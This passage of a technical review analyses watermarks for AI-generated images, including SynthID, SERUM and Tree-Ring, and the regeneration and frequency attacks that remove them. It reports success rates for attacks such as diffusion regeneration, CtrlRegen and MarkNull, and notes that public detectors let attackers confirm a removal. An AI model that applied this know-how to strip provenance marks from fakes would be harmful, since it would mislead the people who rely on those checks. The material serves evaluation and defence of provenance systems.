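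Lee and Cho also point out that Tree-Ring loses some of its ring pattern when it turns the pattern back into noise. This step produces complex numbers, but the generator accepts only real ones, so Tree-Ring discards the imaginary parts. Lee and Cho designed a symmetric pattern that produces only real numbers, which raised detection after regeneration to 97–100%. A version that embeds a QR code reached 99–100%, as did RingID.

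CtrlRegen, which Liu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, uses far more noise than earlier attacks. It starts from entirely new random noise and guides the reconstruction with content and layout information from the marked picture. In Li's tests it corrupted 45% of StegaStamp's bits, enough to evade detection at Zhao's threshold. Tree-Ring survived in 78% of images, presumably because the layout information carried some of the mark into the new image.

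Kociszewski and colleagues tested CtrlRegen and other attacks on their own watermark, SERUM, and on four rivals. SERUM mixes a fixed secret pattern into the starting noise. A small neural network then detects traces of the pattern in the image's latent representation, without running generation backwards. The table gives the percentage of marked images detected at a 1% false positive rate, so random guessing would score 1.

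| Watermark | VAE | Mild diffusion | Strong diffusion | CtrlRegen | Image to video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERUM | 99.9 | 99.7 | 88.5 | 99.6 | 58.2 |
| RingID | 100.0 | 98.2 | 32.6 | 77.8 | 40.2 |
| GaussMarker | 98.4 | 89.3 | 9.7 | 91.1 | 41.4 |
| TrustMark | 57.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 23.2 |
| Stable Signature | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

The first three schemes mark the starting noise. GaussMarker combines the methods of Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading. TrustMark adds its mark to the finished picture. All three starting-noise schemes survived mild regeneration well, but only SERUM survived strong diffusion. In the image-to-video attack, a model turns the marked picture into a short video and the detector examines the last frame. The scene may have moved by that frame, so this attack often fails to preserve the original picture.

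Much of SERUM's advantage comes from training the detector. Kociszewski and colleagues trained it on ordinary distortions such as rotation and compression, but not on the removal attacks. When they left out the distortions, detection fell from 88.5% to 52.3% after strong diffusion and from 99.6% to 86.9% after CtrlRegen. These attacks therefore leave some of the signal behind, and better detectors can recover marks that earlier ones would have missed.

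It also helps if the detector doesn't have to run generation backwards. Kociszewski and colleagues compared latents before and after ordinary distortions and found that this step increased the average difference from 103 to 117. The step is slow as well. Checking 5,000 images took about two hours with GaussMarker, which uses it, and two and a half minutes with SERUM, which doesn't.

These figures may overstate SERUM's robustness somewhat. Kociszewski and colleagues set a separate detection threshold for each ordinary distortion, which isn't possible in practice because the detector has no record of what was done to an image. If they did the same for the removal attacks, detection rates in practice could be lower. SERUM also doesn't preserve the output distribution, since the fixed pattern supplies half the variance of every image's starting noise. Someone with many images made from the same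 pattern might be able to detect it by averaging them.

Watermarks that survive regeneration can still fail against simpler edits. In Kociszewski's tests, cropping an image to three-quarters of its area and scaling it back up cut RingID's detection rate to about 6%, while SERUM's stayed above 99%. Lee and Cho still detected RingID in every cropped image, though they may have used a different kind of crop. In Li's tests, Tree-Ring was not detected in any cropped image.

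### The cost to the picture

Zhou and colleagues ran the diffusion attack on a picture marked with MetaSeal, which embeds a digital signature in the form of a QR code. The attack made the code unreadable, but the picture's PSNR against the unmarked original fell from 35.6 to 23.2 dB, and its SSIM from 0.965 to 0.909. The typical error in a pixel value grew about fourfold. Zhou and colleagues argue that such a loss makes the stolen picture less valuable. These figures appear to come from a single example, but Li and colleagues found similar losses across seven watermarks:

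| Attack | PSNR of attacked pictures | StegaStamp bits wrong | Tree-Ring images still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two VAE attacks | 28–31 dB | 36–37% | 96–98% |
| Diffusion attack of Zhao and colleagues | 23–25 dB | 26% | 85% |
| CtrlRegen | 21–22 dB | 45% | 78% |
| Disentangle and Drop | 26–30 dB | 38% | 53% |

In Li's tests on RivaGAN, both VAE attacks reached over 30 dB, whereas the diffusion attack reached only 25 dB. The VAE results may explain how Zhao and colleagues removed RivaGAN marks at over 30 dB.

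The last row shows Li and colleagues' own attack, in which a trained network separates a picture's visible structure from a small remainder and discards most of that remainder. It uses diffusion only lightly. The attack hid Tree-Ring more often than the others in the table and did less damage than either of the diffusion-based attacks. When Li and colleagues strengthened it enough to hide Tree-Ring in 90% of images, PSNR fell to 18 dB, and they consider images that damaged too poor to count as a success.

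Li and colleagues argue that strong diffusion redraws a picture rather than restoring it. In one supporting experiment without diffusion, putting the discarded remainder back raised the average PSNR from 26.1 to 31.2 dB. With diffusion, it made almost no difference (21.5 against 21.4 dB), because the model had replaced the fine detail. The argument favours their own method and relies on scores that drop when a model adds realistic new texture, but the original detail is still lost.

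How much protection this gives depends on what the attacker wants. Someone stealing an illustrator's work wants that particular drawing, so a regenerated version with altered lines and lettering may be of little use to them. Someone passing off a generated picture as news needs only a convincing scene, and loses almost nothing when regeneration replaces one generated texture with another.

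## What regeneration means for SynthID and image provenance

Google DeepMind built SynthID to help people recognise generated pictures, including faked news photographs. Regeneration does little damage to a fake of that kind, so it can still mislead people, and SynthID can identify it only if the watermark survives.

SynthID-Image, the version for pictures, is a pair of neural networks like HiDDeN's: an encoder that marks a finished picture and a decoder that looks for the mark. Gowal and colleagues train the two together to minimise the average of

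ℓ(D(τ(E(x))), marked) + ℓ(D(τ(x)), unmarked), subject to d(x, E(x)) ≤ b

Here E is the encoder, D is the decoder, x is an image and τ is a random everyday edit, such as cropping or compression. The penalty ℓ is large when the decoder gives the wrong answer. The distance d estimates how different two images look, and b is the largest difference the designers accept. They train the decoder separately to read the hidden message, or payload. SynthID-O, the variant for outside partners, carries 136 bits in a 512 by 512 image.

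The limit on d keeps the marked picture close to the original, so SynthID is a pixel-level watermark of the kind the removal theorem addresses. Gowal and colleagues do not report how large the mark is in a diffusion model's latent space, so it is unknown whether the theorem guarantees removal at practical noise levels.

### Why Google marks finished pictures

Watermarks embedded in the starting noise have often survived regeneration better than those added to finished images. Google nevertheless chose to add SynthID after generation, mostly for practical reasons. It wants one scheme for all its current and future models, and a watermark made during generation depends on the model and might need a new detector for each version. Engineers can also update or disable a separate encoder without changing the generator.

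The speed of checking also matters, because Gowal and colleagues expect social networks, search engines and companies collecting training data to check pictures far more often than anyone marks them. Some starting-noise schemes run generation backwards for every check, which would take a lot of computation at that volume. Marking during generation can also reduce the variety of pictures a model produces, and this is very hard to test for. When the mark is added to a finished picture, the designers can compare the versions with and without it.

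Every added mark alters the picture slightly, and Google allows very little alteration, which limits how strong the mark can be. During development, team members compare marked and unmarked versions side by side and try to pick out the marked one. They aim for a success rate within ten percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing, even though they know what their own marks tend to look like.

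### What Google claims about security

Google's published robustness figures cover everyday edits but not regeneration. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 kinds of edit at random strengths and set the detector to flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures. SynthID-O's detector found 99.98% of the marks, and 99.72% when they set every edit to its harshest level. The best competing watermark scored 90.6% and 83.4%.

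Gowal and colleagues write that they tested and ensured robustness against "off-the-shelf weak re-generation attack models", such as VAEs. They publish no figures for these tests and make no similar claim about diffusion models. They consider perfect security impossible, because defending against many kinds of attack at once would weaken ordinary detection or require a more visible mark. They aim to ensure that outsiders, who cannot inspect the networks, would need too much computing power to carry out attacks at scale.

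This goal is realistic against attacks that query the detector thousands of times, since Google can limit queries. It is harder against regeneration, which needs no queries and uses freely available models.

Google can retrain the decoder to respond to new attacks, but it cannot strengthen the marks in pictures already published. Gowal and colleagues therefore treat each encoder as a fixed version whose marks later decoders must still read.

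### Outside tests

In 2025 researchers at the University of Waterloo tested SynthID with UnMarker, which distorts unusual frequency patterns in a picture instead of regenerating it. The attack worked more than half the time across several systems, including SynthID, according to the university's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*. The United Nations University's *UnMarker the AI tool that exposes the fatal flaw in deepfake defense* reports that SynthID's detection rate fell from 100% to about 21%.

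The latter article also treats any detection rate below 50% as no better than chance, which ignores the false positive rate. If SynthID's detector found 21% of attacked pictures while flagging 0.1% of unmarked ones, a positive result would still be strong evidence that a picture was watermarked, but the detector would miss about four in five attacked pictures.

*MARKNULL* (Cao, Li and colleagues, August 2026) tested regeneration directly against SynthID. The researchers generated 20 pictures with Google's Imagen 3, attacked them in nine ways and asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether each result carried a SynthID mark. The table shows five of the attacks. The quality score is a composite the researchers devised, and higher is better.

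| Attack | Pictures in which Gemini no longer found the mark | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| VAE regeneration | 0% | 4.07 |
| Diffusion regeneration | 100% | 3.66 |
| CtrlRegen+ | 100% | 3.29 |
| UnMarker | 100% | 2.86 |
| MarkNull | 100% | 3.87 |

The first row is consistent with Google's claim about VAEs. The second shows that the plain diffusion attack, published in 2023, was enough to hide the mark in every picture. Cao and colleagues report that this attack takes at most about a second per image, which is hard to reconcile with Google's aim of making attacks too expensive at scale. Their own attack, MarkNull, produced the best image quality of the successful attacks.

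Twenty pictures are enough to rule out a low success rate for diffusion regeneration. If it worked on only 86% of such pictures, it would succeed on all 20 about 5% of the time. By the same calculation, the VAE attack could work on up to about 14% of pictures and still fail on all 20. The sample is too small to show how success varies between types of picture, such as photographs and line drawings.

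The use of Gemini is a bigger weakness, because a chatbot's answer is an indirect reading of the detector, with no score and no published error rate. Cao and colleagues also do not report testing it on unmarked pictures. Gowal and colleagues describe an option for the detector to decline to decide in doubtful cases. If Google's detector does this, Gemini might report it as finding no mark. However, Gemini found the mark in all 20 pictures after VAE regeneration, so it did not fail on every altered image. The result is good evidence that diffusion regeneration usually defeated the public check on these pictures, but not that it erased every trace of the mark.

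Cao and colleagues attribute SynthID's weakness to the watermark being added after the image is generated. Their tests of other watermarks partly support this. After the same diffusion attack, 99.7% of bits were still correct for Gaussian Shading, which marks the starting noise, compared with only 62% for RivaGAN and HiDDeN, two older methods that mark finished images. But Stable Signature, which also marks images during generation, had only 49% of bits correct, about what guessing would give.

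Google has disputed at least one other removal claim. A developer published code and said it could weaken SynthID marks or add them to pictures, and Google replied that the tool could not reliably remove them, according to AI Directory's *Developer claims Google SynthID watermark can be copied or weakened*.

### Where SynthID is in use

SynthID is becoming a shared standard. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that Google had marked more than 180 billion images and videos by October 2026. People were also making over a million checks a day through Google Search, Chrome and the Gemini app. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the public detector reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. OpenAI confirms in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI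 ecosystem* (2026) that it uses SynthID, which it began adding to images in May 2026 and to audio in July.

A shared watermark lets people check one place instead of several. But a method that defeats SynthID may work on pictures from every company that uses it, though the companies' versions may differ.

Public detectors also let attackers check whether a removal attempt worked, which they can now do for themselves. Google bars bulk queries, and OpenAI sets strict rate limits on its own checking service and forbids using repeated queries to remove a watermark. These rules hinder attempts to reverse-engineer the watermark, but someone hiding the origin of one picture needs only a few checks.

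### What a result proves

A detected mark is strong evidence that an AI tool was involved, but it does not show that the picture is false. Google's sample result describes the file only as "made or edited with Google AI", so a photographer who used a Google tool to tidy a background could get the same result as someone who invented the whole scene. An attacker might also try to copy a mark onto a genuine photograph to discredit it. Gowal and colleagues try to prevent this by making each mark depend on the picture that carries it.

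A negative result is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the guide to its checking service, warns that finding no signal does not prove a person made the file. The watermark may have degraded, the picture may predate watermarking, or another company's model may have made it.

A picture with no detected mark may still be AI-made. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 of 1,000 pictures are AI-made, 400 of those carry a mark, and the detector makes no mistakes. It finds no mark in 600 pictures, 100 of which are AI-made, so a negative result lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made from 50% to about 17%. If attackers remove a tenth of the marks, the detector finds no mark in 640 pictures, 140 of which are AI-made, and the chance after a negative result rises to about 22%.

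The answer also depends on what share of the pictures are AI-made. If 900 of the 1,000 were AI-made and 80% of those carried marks, a picture with no detected mark would still have a 64% chance of being AI-made. For a fact-checker who mostly receives suspicious pictures, a negative result is therefore much less reassuring than the first example suggests.

These averages understate the problem because people who want to deceive have a reason to remove marks, while most people who generate pictures don't. If 20 of the 400 marked pictures in the first example are deliberate fakes, and their makers remove all 20 marks, the chance that a picture with no detected mark is AI-made rises only from 17% to 19%. The detector still finds 95% of the marks originally added, but it catches none of the 20 fakes. People who want to deceive can also use a model that adds no watermark.

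### Signed metadata, fingerprints and traces

Google and OpenAI both expect watermarks to work alongside other methods, mainly signed metadata in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The metadata records where a file came from and how it was created or edited, and a cryptographic signature identifies the issuer. This gives far more detail than a watermark and is hard to fake, since a forger would need a trusted issuer's signing key. OpenAI counts a picture as its own only if a valid record names OpenAI as the issuer and includes an AI-generation step.

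Uploading a file, changing its format or taking a screenshot can remove its signed metadata. OpenAI presents SynthID as the backup for such cases, and the combination makes sense against accidental loss. It helps much less against regeneration, because the attack produces a new file without the original's signed metadata and can also remove the watermark.

C2PA is more useful for showing that a picture is genuine than for exposing one that is AI-made. A news agency that wants readers to trust its photograph has good reason to keep the signature intact, but someone passing off a generated image as real will want to remove a label that says "AI-made". Missing metadata proves little, because many files lose theirs without any intent to deceive.

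In fingerprinting, the company that generates a picture computes a short numerical summary of its appearance, called a fingerprint, and stores it in a database. To check a picture later, the company computes its fingerprint and searches the database for a close match, which doesn't require any hidden signal to survive in the picture. An attack that keeps the scene recognisable should also keep the fingerprint similar, so this method is the most promising of the three against regeneration.

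Its main weakness is false matches, which become more common as the database grows. Even if two unrelated pictures matched by chance only once in 100 billion comparisons (another invented figure), a search through 180 billion records would return an average of 1.8 false matches. Storage is also expensive, and Gowal and colleagues suggest keeping records only for a limited period, which would make older pictures untraceable. A picture made on someone's own computer with an open model leaves no record.

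Gowal and colleagues also propose combining fingerprints with watermarks, so that a picture counts as Google's only if it has both the right payload and a matching record. This makes forgery harder but doesn't help against removal, because a picture that has lost its watermark fails the test. To catch regenerated pictures, a company would have to accept a fingerprint match alone and deal with the false matches.

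A third approach is to look for traces of the attack itself. Cao and colleagues run a suspect picture backwards through a diffusion model to estimate its starting noise, regenerate the picture from that noise and measure how much it changed. Pictures altered by their own attacks generally changed more than untouched ones. For one watermark, SleeperMark, the test caught over 90% of attacked pictures with few false alarms. The amounts of change in attacked and untouched pictures overlapped more when the researchers used the faster version of MarkNull.

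They tested this only on their own attacks, and compared the attacked pictures with clean watermarked ones, not with ordinary photographs that people had compressed or retouched. Plain diffusion regeneration might be harder to catch, because the test detects details that a diffusion model would not naturally produce, and a regenerated picture gets its details from such a model. Even a reliable test might not distinguish an attack from innocent processing, such as sharpening an old photograph.

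### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) cites the Act as the reason for its new text watermarks. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied this duty from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers have since changed some of the Act's deadlines, so the date for a given provider depends on the amended text.

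The Act requires marking methods to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account cost, the limits of each type of content and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A watermark can meet this standard without surviving every attack, so SynthID's failure against diffusion regeneration does not by itself put a provider in breach.

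But the standard can rise as the technology improves. Some watermarks made during generation already survive attacks that appear to defeat SynthID, and a regulator could ask why a company that controls its own generator does not use one. The company could reply that such marks are slower to check and tie the detector to a particular model. It could add that the Act also requires interoperability, which favours a mark that many companies share. Article 50 places the marking duty on providers and does not itself prohibit others from removing the marks.
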